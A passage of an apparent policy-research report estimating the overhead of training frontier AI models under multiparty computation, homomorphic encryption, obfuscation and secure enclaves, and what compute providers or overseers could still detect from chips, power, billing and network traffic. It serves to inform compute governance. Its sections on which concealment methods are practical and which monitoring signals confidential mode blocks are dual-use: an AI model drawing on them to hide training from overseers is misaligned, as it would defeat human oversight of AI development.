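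Training also produces a wider range of numbers than integers of this kind handle well. Xie and colleagues found that 91 per cent of one set of values in the optimiser, the part of training that updates the weights, were too small to represent, so they scaled them up. Their method for rounding products sometimes produced very large errors, so the parties secretly discarded any step with an implausible result. They discarded about 10 per cent of steps on short texts and half on the longest ones. Final accuracy stayed within two percentage points of that from ordinary training.

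### What researchers have trained

Early progress was fast. According to *Orca* (Jawalkar, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), the time to train a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, fell from years to months, then weeks, then a day. *Piranha* (Watson, Wagh and Popa, 2022) achieved the one-day result by moving existing protocols for two, three and four parties onto GPUs, which made training 16 to 48 times faster. Its largest network, a version of the image classifier VGG-16, has over 100 million parameters, about a thousand times as many as the largest network in the homomorphic encryption experiments.

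Some of that speed came from weaker protection. Watson and colleagues' system reveals intermediate values when it computes softmax. *Spin* reports that training failed with the fully secret version, with accuracy staying at about 10 per cent, no better than guessing. With the intermediate values revealed, the protected network reached 55 per cent, against 67 per cent for ordinary training.

Jawalkar and colleagues kept every value secret and trained a much smaller network, with 200,000 parameters, to 59.6 per cent accuracy in 45 minutes. They used function secret sharing, in which a dealer prepares keys in advance that let each party work out a comparison almost on its own. This cut the traffic during training by a factor of 98 compared with the larger Piranha network. But the keys must also be sent to the parties. For one training step on VGG-16, the keys took up 15.1 GB and would take 12.8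 seconds to transfer, while the step itself took 2.5 seconds. The 45 minutes exclude preparing and transferring the keys. Jawalkar and colleagues did not attempt ImageNet, a much larger image collection, because they expected training on it to take years.

More recent work has turned to fine-tuning language models. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) reports figures for two parties jointly adjusting every weight of RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters. One step on 512-token texts reportedly took about 10 minutes and 970 GB of traffic on a 3 Gbps network. These figures are inconsistent, since the network would need more than 20 minutes to carry 970 GB even if that total counts both directions. The paper's figures for a complete fine-tuning run on short texts, 65.9 hours and 67.4 TB, are more plausible.

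Most later systems avoid this work by training less. *SecP-Tuning* leaves the model unchanged and searches for a better prompt, which removes the backward pass. *PriFFT* (2025) covers models of up to 355 million parameters but trains only their final layers. Xie and colleagues did run the backward pass in secret, but only for about 131,000 added weights (LoRA) in the last eight of the model's 24 blocks. Their training set for the main task contained only 32 sentences.

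*Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in the Training Phase* (Ma, 2025), a master's thesis from Leiden, compared the time taken by the same training with and without protection. The model was a single layer that sorted clothing photographs into 46 classes, using features that an ordinary model had already extracted. Training took 1.23 seconds unprotected and 12,325 seconds under multiparty computation, about 10,000 times as long. Communication accounted for 77 per cent of the protected training time.

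All runs in the table below used two parties. The times for Xie and colleagues and for Jawalkar and colleagues exclude the preparation of helper values or keys.

| Source | What the parties trained | Network | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues, as reported by Jawalkar and colleagues | VGG-16, over 100 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 | 9.4 Gbps | 19.5 hours | 65 TB |
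| Jawalkar and colleagues | Image classifier, 200,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10 | 9.4 Gbps | 45 minutes | 662 GB |
| Ma | One layer, about 24,000 parameters, on 20,895 images | Two small cloud machines | 3.4 hours | 64 GB |
| *SecP-Tuning* | All weights of RoBERTa-large, on short texts | 3 Gbps | 65.9 hours | 67.4 TB |
| Xie and colleagues | About 131,000 added weights in RoBERTa-large, on 32 short texts | 3 Gbps | 2.5 hours | 3.9 TB per party |

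### The overhead factor

Only Ma reports the overhead factor directly, and that figure is for a tiny model on weak hardware. The other overhead factors can be estimated by counting operations, as in the previous section.

Each step of Xie and colleagues' training covers about 544 tokens and needs roughly 330 billion operations in the eight protected blocks. Each party had an Nvidia A100, which would do these operations unprotected in about 3 milliseconds at the half precision common in AI training, or 50 milliseconds at single precision. The protected step took 59.6 seconds, which is about 19,000 times as long as the half-precision estimate and 1,200 times as long as the single-precision one.

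For VGG-16, a step on 128 images would take about 18 milliseconds unprotected on the GPU that Jawalkar and colleagues used. Their system took 2.5 seconds, about 140 times as long, though in this comparison it used the same weaker approximations as Piranha. Including the time to deliver the keys raises the factor to about 830. Piranha's factor is nearly 1,000.

These factors are mostly well below the 10,000 to 1 million estimated for packed homomorphic encryption. Ma's thesis also suggests that multiparty computation is faster. A version that encrypted only the forward pass with CKKS took 66 hours, while a comparable run under multiparty computation took 1.2 hours, though on different hardware.

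The overhead would probably be lower for larger models. Doubling a layer's width roughly quadruples the matrix arithmetic but only doubles the number of activations, so the slow non-linear functions take up a smaller share of the total. This gain is limited, because the matrix layers alone took 4.9 seconds in Xie and colleagues' forward pass, which is 100 to 1,600 times the estimate for the whole unprotected step. Some of that time was communication, which a faster network would reduce.

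The data volumes would be a problem at any plausible factor. In Xie and colleagues' work, each party exchanged about 48 MB per token, for eight blocks of a model that is small by current standards and whose original weights were public. At that rate, training on ten trillion tokens would require each party to exchange about 480 exabytes, or roughly 500 terabits per second on average over 90 days. Function secret sharing could cut the traffic during training, but the keys that the dealer has to deliver would offset much of the saving.

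### Running finished models

Multiparty computation is much more advanced for inference than for training, and headlines about fast private AI usually refer to inference. Knott and colleagues found that private inference was 300 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary inference in tests where all the parties ran on one machine. Jawalkar and colleagues privately classified an ImageNet photograph in less than a second.

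Language models are slower. *Comet* (2025) reports that two models with about 7 billion parameters both took more than an hour to produce 16 tokens over a 5 Gbps connection, and that sending messages took over 90 per cent of that time. *FuseFSS* (2026) argues that newer GPU systems show that secure inference with such models can be practical, although engineers must still design and check a separate protocol for each type of operation.

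Using better protocols and keeping less data secret can greatly reduce traffic. In *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026), function secret sharing cut the traffic for one prediction from 481 MB to 41.5 MB. Keeping only the drug secret, and redesigning the model around that, cut it to about half a megabyte.

Little of this gain carries over to a frontier training run. A hospital can wait a few seconds for one private prediction, but a developer has to process trillions of tokens. Training also needs the backward pass and the optimiser, and a numerical error that would spoil one prediction during inference can distort every later training step. Xie and colleagues avoided most of the matrix traffic by making the weights public, which a developer training from scratch cannot do.

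### Who must not collude

Secret sharing protects data only while the parties keep their shares apart. If the two parties in the example pooled their shares, they would add 60 and 48 and recover the 7. Knott and colleagues prove that their protocol keeps data private even if all parties but one collude, as long as they otherwise follow the rules. Protocols that also withstand parties who cheat take more computation.

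The dealer must also be independent. If the dealer told one party that a = 3, that party could work out the secret, x = 7, because it has already seen that x − a = 4. Xie et al. and Jawalkar et al. both rely on a dealer who colludes with neither party.

These assumptions suit two hospitals that want to train a model on their joint records without showing them to each other. They fit a developer avoiding oversight much less well, because one organisation would control all the parties. The protocol could then keep secrets only from whoever owns the machines. If a single compute provider hosts every party, it holds all the shares and could in principle combine them. Ma's two test machines, for example, were both rented from Amazon in the same data centre zone. The thesis assumes that all the parties belong to one company and behave honestly, so privacy depends on that company's own access rules.

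A tenant would therefore depend on separate providers that do not cooperate. An overseer with authority over all of them could order them to combine their shares, which goes further than the record-sharing that Heim and colleagues propose. The overseer would have to act during the run or require the providers to keep copies, since machines do not normally store the contents of their memory. The tenant would also have to send enormous volumes of data between the providers, which their network records would show.

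An operator gains even less, since it can withhold its code and data, and splitting them among its own machines would only slow the run down.

Like homomorphic encryption, the protocol leaves the program visible, so a provider could still tell that it was training a model. In Xie and colleagues' system, both parties can see the original model, the training settings, the shape of the added weights and the length of each text. But the provider could no longer inspect the content. Knott and colleagues warn that nobody can examine a model's intermediate values, or even its outputs, unless all the parties agree to reveal them. This makes it harder to check a model's quality or find tampered training data, and an inspector would face the same obstacle.

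### Program obfuscation

Software companies scramble their code to make it harder to copy, but a determined expert can usually unscramble it. Cryptographers want a guarantee of security that rests on a hard mathematical problem.

Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal nothing beyond its outputs. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program, so researchers turned to a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (2017) defines it for pairs of programs that compute the same function and have similar size and running time. After obfuscation, no efficient attacker can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. For example, if one program computes (n + 1)² and another computes n² + 2n + 1, such an attacker could not reliably tell from an obfuscated version which formula the programmer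 had used.

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) guarantees only that the obfuscated program leaks no more than any other program of similar size that does the same job. It may still leak whatever all such programs have in common, and whoever runs it can study its outputs on inputs they choose. So iO alone does not guarantee that a compute provider would fail to recognise a training program.

For years cryptographers did not know whether iO was possible under assumptions they trusted. A construction published in 2020 convinced most experts that it was. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, the security specialist Schneier (2020) called it an amazing theoretical result. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) propose a simpler method in *Diamond iO*, but write that iO "remains far from practical". They attribute much of the inefficiency to a step that repeats an encryption procedure for every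 bit of the input.

The size of obfuscated programs has been another obstacle. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reports that the analysis of one early line of constructions gave an obfuscated size that grew with the 10.92th power of the original formula's size, later improved to the fifth power. Ignoring constant factors, a formula with 1,000 parts would grow to about 6 × 10^32 parts under the first method and 10^15 under the second. In newer constructions, size grows far more slowly, and in one it depends only on the secret part of the program. These results are theoretical, and obfuscated programs can still be impractically large even when their size grows slowly.

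Working implementations have handled only very small programs, such as short logic formulas with a single bit of output. Banescu, Ochoa and colleagues (2015) timed an early candidate in *Benchmarking Indistinguishability Obfuscation* and found it "far away from being practical". PSE, an Ethereum research group, is developing a successor to Diamond iO. In its 2026 roadmap, *Machina iO*, the group put the project at 10 per cent complete. It planned to demonstrate the first iO with practical performance, on an input of about 64 bits, in the third quarter of 2026, or else to estimate what hardware that would need.

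Sixty-four bits can hold eight letters of text, while one MNIST image of a handwritten digit takes 6,272 bits, and training processes tens of thousands of such images many times. Nobody has published a neural network of any size trained under indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), so there is no measured overhead to compare with that of the other techniques.

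## Training inside secure enclaves

In a secure enclave, the chip decrypts data as it arrives, computes on the decrypted data at ordinary speed, and encrypts whatever it sends out, so enclaves are far faster than the cryptographic methods. On a single server with eight GPUs, confidential training that updates every weight has taken about 1.1 to 1.3 times as long as ordinary training. Enclaves also hide the customer's program, which homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation leave readable. But a frontier run needs thousands of servers working together, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of confidential training on more than one server.

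### How the protection works

With Nvidia's current chips, the protected area covers both the CPU and the GPUs of a server. The customer's code and training data sit in a confidential virtual machine, which recent server CPUs from Intel and AMD can run. An ordinary virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and the hypervisor, the program that manages it, can read everything inside. In a confidential one, the CPU encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds. The compute provider can start or stop the machine but cannot read its contents.

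A GPU has its own memory, so it needs its own protection. Nvidia has published few details of how this works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced it together from experiments on an H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. In confidential mode, the GPU keeps the customer's data in a protected region of memory, and a firewall stops the host (the provider's side of the server) from reading it. The firewall also covers most of the GPU's registers, which hold the settings and readings that administrators normally use to manage a chip. Gu and colleagues read all of the roughly four million register addresses in both modes. About 8 per cent returned a value in ordinary mode, compared with only 1,042, or 0.02 per cent, in confidential mode, where nearly all the others returned zero. They called on Nvidia to explain what the registers that are still readable contain.

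The provider could tap the connections between the CPU and the GPU, so the CPU encrypts each item of data and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of memory that both can reach. The GPU fetches the item, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into protected memory. Results return the same way. The keys all derive from a secret that the driver software and the GPU establish at start-up. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for an H100, for different channels and directions.

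GPUs in the same server also exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection. The two latest generations on sale in 2025 treat this traffic differently, according to Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). On Hopper chips (the H100 and H200), one virtual machine takes all eight GPUs in a server, and the NVLink traffic stays unencrypted. Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300) encrypt it, and one virtual machine can use up to eight GPUs.

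Before handing over any secrets, the customer checks that the GPU is genuine. Nvidia burns a unique private key into each chip during manufacture. The chip derives a signing key from it and signs a report containing fingerprints of its firmware and settings. The customer's software checks the signature against Nvidia's certificates and compares the fingerprints with reference values. The GPU accepts programs only after this attestation succeeds. The customer can then release the keys that decrypt the model, as Nvidia describes in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

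Training inside an enclave adds little overhead because the data and weights are unencrypted inside the GPU. Multiplications run at their usual speed, and the system encrypts only what crosses the GPU's boundary. Loading training text takes little time. A million tokens at 4 bytes each take up 4 MB, which transfers in less than a millisecond even at the 10 GB per second that confidential mode allows. The weights stay in GPU memory from one step to the next. The remaining source of overhead is the traffic between GPUs, and every training step produces a lot of it.

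The secrecy depends on the chip's physical defences. Someone who opened the package and probed the memory inside could in principle read everything. Nvidia does not try to protect against such attacks, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

### Training on one server

The lowest reported performance losses for training come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Both work at Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in showing that confidential mode slows computing little, but their comparison was careful. They ran each job twice on the same server with eight B200 GPUs, changing only whether confidential mode was on. They rebooted between runs because an early test without a reboot had shown a 16 per cent loss on a job where the true loss was 2 per cent.

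They trained an in-house dense model with 41 billion parameters, which uses all its weights for every token, and an in-house mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion, which uses only some of them. In both cases the eight GPUs shared a single copy of the model, so they had to exchange partial results many times in each step.

Tinfoil, which sells AI inference inside enclaves and so also benefits if the overhead is small, found larger losses. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) timed the fine-tuning of two open models on eight-GPU servers, one Hopper and one Blackwell. They did one run in each mode, usually with 80 to 100 measured steps. The table converts their throughput losses into overhead factors.

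| Study | Model and type of training | GPUs | Change in confidential mode | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 41-billion dense, 16-bit | 8 × B200 | Step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds | 1.13 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41-billion dense, 8-bit | 8 × B200 | Step from 14.5 to 18.0 seconds | 1.24 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 43-billion mixture of experts | 8 × B200 | Step from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds | 1.11 |
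| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 8 × H200 | Throughput down 18.0% | 1.22 |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 8 × B300 | Throughput down 21.0% | 1.27 |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 × H200 | Throughput down 32.3% | 1.48 |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 × B300 | Throughput down 29.7% | 1.42 |

LoRA slows down the most because it needs less computation in each step. The CPU still has to launch the GPU's work and coordinate the exchanges, and confidential mode slows these tasks regardless of how much arithmetic follows. A frontier run updates every weight and does a lot of computation in each step, so the other rows are a better guide to its slowdown.

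Asad and Grunseid summarise their result as a loss of 10 to 13 per cent, but this leaves out their 8-bit run, which lost more. Lower precision is attractive to developers because it is usually faster. Asad and Grunseid suggest that the 8-bit loss was larger because 8-bit numbers shorten the calculations but not the communication, so communication takes up a larger share of the step. Their timings don't fit this explanation well, since the 8-bit step took longer than the 16-bit one even without protection. A safer estimate for this kind of training would be a loss of 10 to 25 per cent.

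### Where the time goes

Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire training slowdown to collective communication. Confidential mode did not slow matrix arithmetic or change the share of time the GPUs were busy. In separate tests on four GPUs, it slowed an all-reduce, the operation in which chips add up their results, from 185 to 156 GB per second. It slowed an all-to-all exchange, which mixture-of-experts models use heavily, from 149 to 130 GB per second. Asad and Grunseid describe both slowdowns as about 10 per cent, but by their figures the drops are 16 and 13 per cent.

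The slower all-reduce probably does not explain all of the 13 per cent increase in training step time. At 16 per cent lower speed, an all-reduce takes about 19 per cent longer, so communication would have to take up about 70 per cent of the step to cause the full increase. That seems too much for an efficient run.

Verma and Drean found two other effects that could contribute to the slowdown. Each exchange between GPUs took an extra 10 to 15 microseconds on Blackwell. The delay was almost as long on Hopper, which does not encrypt this traffic, so they attributed it to the GPU's firmware rather than to encryption. Blackwell's confidential mode also disables a feature that lets the switch between the GPUs do some of the addition. The GPUs have to do it themselves, which takes bandwidth and computing time.

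In Asad and Grunseid's training tests, GPUs drew slightly less power in confidential mode than without it, because they spent more time waiting for each other. A confidential run therefore uses about as much power as an ordinary one, for somewhat longer, which matters for attempts to recognise training from its electricity use.

Benchmarks of inference vary much more:

- Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured losses of 4 to 8 per cent on H100s.
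- On a single H100, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that ordinary mode produced 18 to 21 per cent more tokens.
- The gap reached 45 to 70 per cent when Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, made one GPU keep switching between models, because every switch sends a whole model through the encrypted link.
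- Nvidia reports losses of 1 to 7.5 per cent on a B300 server with software adapted to confidential mode.

Inference produces one token at a time in many short steps, each with a fixed delay, so the slowdown from confidential mode depends heavily on the software and on how many requests the server handles together. Fixed delays matter less in training because the steps are longer. Asad and Grunseid found that launching a task on a GPU took up to 31 microseconds in confidential mode. At that rate, a thousand launches would add only about 0.03 seconds to a 14-second training step.

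### Why a 2025 study found far larger slowdowns

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a very different result in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. They trained six models using data parallelism, in which each GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. After each batch, the GPUs combine their gradients, the proposed changes to the weights. With four GPUs, a confidential training step took 8.68 times as long as an ordinary one on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2 XL. With eight GPUs, these figures rose to 16 and 81.8.

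The slowdown grows with the number of GPUs because adding up gradients across more GPUs takes more encrypted transfers. The GPUs are arranged in a ring, and each passes pieces of its gradients to its neighbour until all of them have the total. With four GPUs this takes six rounds. In each round a GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives, so it performs 12 operations in total. With eight GPUs it performs 28. GPT-2 XL needed 142 of these full exchanges in every training step, or 1,704 encryptions and decryptions per GPU with four GPUs.

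Lee and colleagues then combined the gradients into fewer, larger messages, which cut the slowdown for GPT-2 XL to 3.03 times with four GPUs and 1.62 times with two. They also report that the change made the four-GPU run 7.31 times faster, which is inconsistent with the first figure because it would leave a slowdown of about 5.7 times. Either way, much of the 41.6-times slowdown came from software settings that suit ordinary training, where small messages let the GPUs communicate while they compute.

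Hardware probably accounts for most of the remaining gap. Nvidia had not yet released the software for confidential training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues emulated it. They wrote their own encryption code and ran it on the GPU's general-purpose cores, whereas Blackwell chips encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed. The emulation came within 16 per cent of a real confidential H100, but that check used one GPU and so could not test the encryption of traffic between GPUs, which caused the slowdown. Lee and colleagues also chose a stricter standard than Nvidia's own eight-GPU mode for the H100, which leaves NVLink unencrypted. They assumed an attacker might tap the connections between GPUs.

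The slowdown also depended on how Lee and colleagues divided the work. Each GPU had to hold all of GPT-2 XL, which left enough memory for only one text at a time. Each step therefore involved very little computation but still required the GPUs to exchange up to 6 GB of gradients. Processing more text per step would have added computation but no more gradients, so the slowdown would have been smaller. When they instead split the model between two GPUs, confidential training was only 21 per cent slower, close to the 2026 results.

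Measurements on real confidential hardware are therefore the better guide to what happens inside one server. The 2025 study is still a useful warning about the slower connections between servers, because encrypting many small messages can take up most of a run's time.

### From one server to thousands

At eight GPUs per server, the 60,000 chips that Heim and colleagues estimated for a 10^26 FLOP run would fill 7,500 servers. In an ordinary cluster, a server's network card can use GPUDirect RDMA to read results straight from a GPU's memory and send them to another server. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this feature. The data must instead go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the other GPU, passing through the slow encrypted link between CPU and GPU at both ends. Neither they nor Lee and colleagues measured the effect, but Lee and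 colleagues expect the CPU's encryption to become the main bottleneck beyond eight GPUs.

Published link speeds allow a rough estimate of the overhead when many servers train together. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second between the CPU and a GPU in confidential mode, against about 50 without it. If many servers each held a copy of their dense 41-billion-parameter model and combined gradients after every step, each of a server's eight GPUs would have about 10 GB of gradients to combine, at 2 bytes per weight. A standard all-reduce sends and receives roughly twice that amount, which would take 2 seconds in confidential mode and 0.4 seconds otherwise. Adding these times to the measured steps raises the overhead factor from 1.13 to about 1.24. For the mixture-of-experts model, the factor rises from 1.11 to about 1.8 because the steps are much shorter.

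The true figure could be higher or lower. Published measurements of the encrypted link on Blackwell range from 3.5 to 15 GB per second, and the estimate leaves out the work of encrypting network traffic. Frontier models may also be too large for one server, in which case the servers would have to exchange partial results as well as gradients. But developers can keep GPUs computing while gradients are in transit. Even if training ran several times slower, enclaves would add far less overhead than the cryptographic techniques.

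Other overheads of a long run are also unknown. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation and starting a confidential virtual machine take. A large run would have to do both on thousands of servers, and again whenever one failed. The published tests are short, while a frontier run lasts weeks or months.

Newer hardware may shorten the path data takes through the CPU. A standard called TDISP lets a GPU or network card join the protected area and exchange encrypted data with it directly. Blackwell GPUs can support TDISP, but only with a compatible CPU and software, and Asad and Grunseid's system did not yet support it.

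Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, extends one protected area from 8 GPUs to the 72 in a rack, so more of the traffic could stay on fast connections. Nvidia advertises near-native performance but gives no training figures. Nvidia also offers AI labs a version for dedicated machines, in which the lab controls the software and the infrastructure provider cannot see inside. A large developer could therefore buy this protection as a standard product.

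### What the compute provider can still see

Confidential mode hides most of what a provider could learn from inside the server, but it barely affects the provider's business records or measurements taken from outside it.

| Information | Ordinary rental | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Program, training data and weights | Readable with privileged access | Hidden |
| GPU memory and most registers | Open to the host's administrators | Blocked |
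| GPU performance counters and profiling | Available | Switched off |
| Readings from the server's management controller | Detailed | Basic card health only |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Visible | Visible |
| Electricity use of the server or rack | Visible | Visible |
| Volume and timing of traffic between servers | Visible | Visible, with the contents encrypted |

The most important loss for an overseer is the performance counters, which show how hard different parts of the chip are working and could help a classifier recognise training. Nvidia turned them off deliberately because, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, an observer could use them to infer what the GPU was doing. Customers lose them too, unless they switch to a development mode that keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on.

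Server owners also use a small separate computer, the management controller, to monitor and repair machines remotely. In confidential mode, the GPU gives this controller only anonymous information about the card's health. Nertney and Mandakolathur do not specify whether this information includes power draw. Either way, a provider can measure power outside the GPU, at the server's power supply or for the whole rack.

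The protection also has small leaks. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypted the content of its management commands but left most of the accompanying information readable, such as markers showing which commands were waiting. They also logged 4,394 memory transfers and found that a transfer's duration could reveal its approximate size. An overseer should not rely on leaks like these, because the team reported them to Nvidia with recommended fixes, and a later version may close them.

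Network traffic is more reliable evidence. GPUs within a server exchange data over NVLink rather than the provider's network, so a job that fits in one server can run without visible traffic to other machines. But a frontier run uses many servers, which have to combine results at every step. Their encrypted data passes through the provider's switches, where the provider can measure its volume and timing.

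Billing records also remain useful for estimating training computation. At an overhead factor of 1.1 to 1.3, a provider that ignored the overhead would overestimate the computation by only 10 to 30 per cent. Its assumed utilisation rate could easily be wrong by as much.

The provider can also stop the work by cutting off the network or power, which Nvidia's design is not meant to prevent. But no one could inspect the machine afterwards, because the keys exist only while the virtual machine is running, and the system destroys them when it shuts down or the GPU resets. A provider that suspected a customer would have to rely on evidence gathered from outside the machine, or ask the customer for proof before the run ended.

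When an operator trains on its own hardware, confidential mode would mainly affect a verifier that planned to monitor the GPUs with software on the host. The firewall would block that software, just as it blocks a cloud provider's.

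## What the overheads would mean in chips, electricity and sites

A frontier run inside secure enclaves would need only somewhat more chips and electricity than an unprotected one. Under multiparty computation, it would draw about as much power as the whole AI industry, and under homomorphic encryption, more than the United States generates. An overseer can therefore all but rule out the cryptographic techniques at this scale by looking at chips, power and buildings, but this evidence is much less useful for ruling out enclaves.

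### The run without protection

Consider a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At the 34 per cent utilisation that Heim and colleagues assumed, it performs about 2.9 × 10^19 operations a day, so the run needs

10^26 ÷ (2.9 × 10^19) ≈ 3.4 million chip-days,

or about 38,000 chips working for 90 days.

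Each chip is rated at 700 watts, but the servers, network equipment and cooling also draw power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, puts the total draw of an AI data centre at roughly twice the rated power of its chips. That makes about 1.4 kW per chip and 54 MW for the cluster.

Heim and colleagues give 60,000 chips for the same run, assuming the same utilisation and duration. Their figure implies a peak speed of about 630 trillion operations per second per chip, well below Nvidia's 16-bit specification. A lower estimate is also reasonable. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre estimates assumes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If utilisation held up, 19,000 chips would be enough. The uncertainty is therefore about a factor of three, which matters for enclaves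 but hardly at all for techniques that multiply the work by a thousand or more.

### Adding the overhead

Five overhead factors cover the range of the measurements. The lowest, 1.13, was measured in an enclave on one server, and 3 is a cautious allowance for enclaves running across many servers. A factor of 1,000 is a mid-range value for multiparty computation, and 10,000 and 1 million are the low and high estimates for homomorphic encryption.

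For scale, the US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) puts US generation at 4,425 TWh in 2025, an average of 505 GW, and forecasts 4,539 TWh for 2026. World demand in 2025 was 31,779 TWh, an average of 3.6 TW, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) implies a similar total, with renewables generating 10,730 TWh, or 33.8 per cent of the world's electricity.

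| Overhead factor | Technique | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | Compared with average US generation | Compared with average world demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 38,000 | 54 MW | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 1.13 | Enclave, as measured on one server | 43,000 | 60 MW | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| 3 | Enclave, allowance for many servers | 115,000 | 160 MW | 0.03% | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | Multiparty computation | 38 million | 54 GW | 11% | 1.5% |
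| 10,000 | Homomorphic encryption, low estimate | 380 million | 535 GW | 106% | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | Homomorphic encryption, high estimate | 38 billion | 54 TW | 106 times | 15 times |

Most estimates of the overhead of homomorphic encryption exceed a factor of 100,000. At that factor, the run would draw 5.4 TW, one and a half times the world's electricity use.

The largest data centres are far smaller than this. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in November 2026 was Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 MW, compared with 946 MW at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 and 824 MW at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. These figures exclude cooling. Adding Epoch AI's default of 20 per cent for companies such as Amazon brings New Carlisle to about 1,240 MW.

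An enclave run would take up 5 to 13 per cent of that site. A run under multiparty computation would fill 43 such sites, and one under homomorphic encryption would fill 430 by the lowest estimate. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028, and a run under multiparty computation would need about 20 sites of that size.

Even 54 GW is a very large load to add to a grid. The EIA expects the United States to add 92 GW of solar and wind capacity over 2026 and 2027, which would supply only about 25 GW on average because sun and wind are intermittent. All the world's AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The typical cost of a data centre in Epoch AI's model is roughly $30 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, data centres for the run would cost about $1.6 trillion under multiparty computation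 and $16 trillion under the lowest estimate for homomorphic encryption.

The chips would be just as hard to obtain. In early 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that all the AI chips sold so far had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s. If the stock grew 2.5-fold during the year, as quarterly sales have, it would now be around 38 million H100 equivalents. A developer using multiparty computation would then need every AI chip in the world for three months.

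Newer chips do more work per watt, so the table somewhat overstates the electricity needed. Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and its power use works out at 0.63 kW per H100-equivalent, before cooling. With chips like these, the table's power figures would fall by a little over a third, but the lowest estimate for homomorphic encryption would still take two-thirds of US electricity generation.

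### Taking longer instead

A developer could also accept a longer run instead of buying more chips. The next table shows how long the run would take on the 38,000 H100s of the unprotected run and on the whole of Colossus 2.

| Overhead factor | Time on 38,000 H100s (54 MW) | Time on all of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 days | 2.3 days |
| 1.13 | 102 days | 2.6 days |
| 3 | 9 months | 7 days |
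| 1,000 | 246 years | 6.3 years |
| 10,000 | 2,500 years | 63 years |
| 1,000,000 | 246,000 years | 6,300 years |

A training run that took 1.13 times as long inside an enclave would finish 12 days late, which a developer could easily tolerate. Developers have already been lengthening their runs, though these still last months. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training times.

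If a training run took 6.3 years on the world's largest site, a competitor who started much later could finish first. Chip performance per dollar has improved by 49 per cent a year since 2023, and if that continued, the same money would buy about twelve times as much computing by the end of the run. The finished model would also be badly out of date. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and if that continued, frontier runs would by then use hundreds of thousands of times as much compute as a 10^26 run.

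### When a protected run would fit in one site

The overhead factor at which a 10^26 run would just fit into the largest existing site in 90 days is

1.5 million ÷ 38,000 ≈ 39.

The argument that cryptographic protection is too slow to matter would need to be reconsidered if someone demonstrated training at scale with an overhead below a factor of about 40. That threshold is 25 with Heim and colleagues' 60,000 chips and about 78 with 8-bit arithmetic. A developer willing to occupy the whole site for a year could tolerate a factor of about 160.

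The chips, electricity and sites needed to hide a training run depend heavily on the run's size. The largest run in Epoch AI's records used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, an xAI model released in 2025. The largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger, but developers rarely publish the figures. If the trend of fivefold growth a year continued, the largest run in 2026 would use about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

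| Run | FLOP | H100s for 90 days, unprotected | Power | Overhead factor that would fill Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty limit proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues | 10^24 | 380 | 0.5 MW | 3,900 |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 3,800 | 5 MW | 390 |
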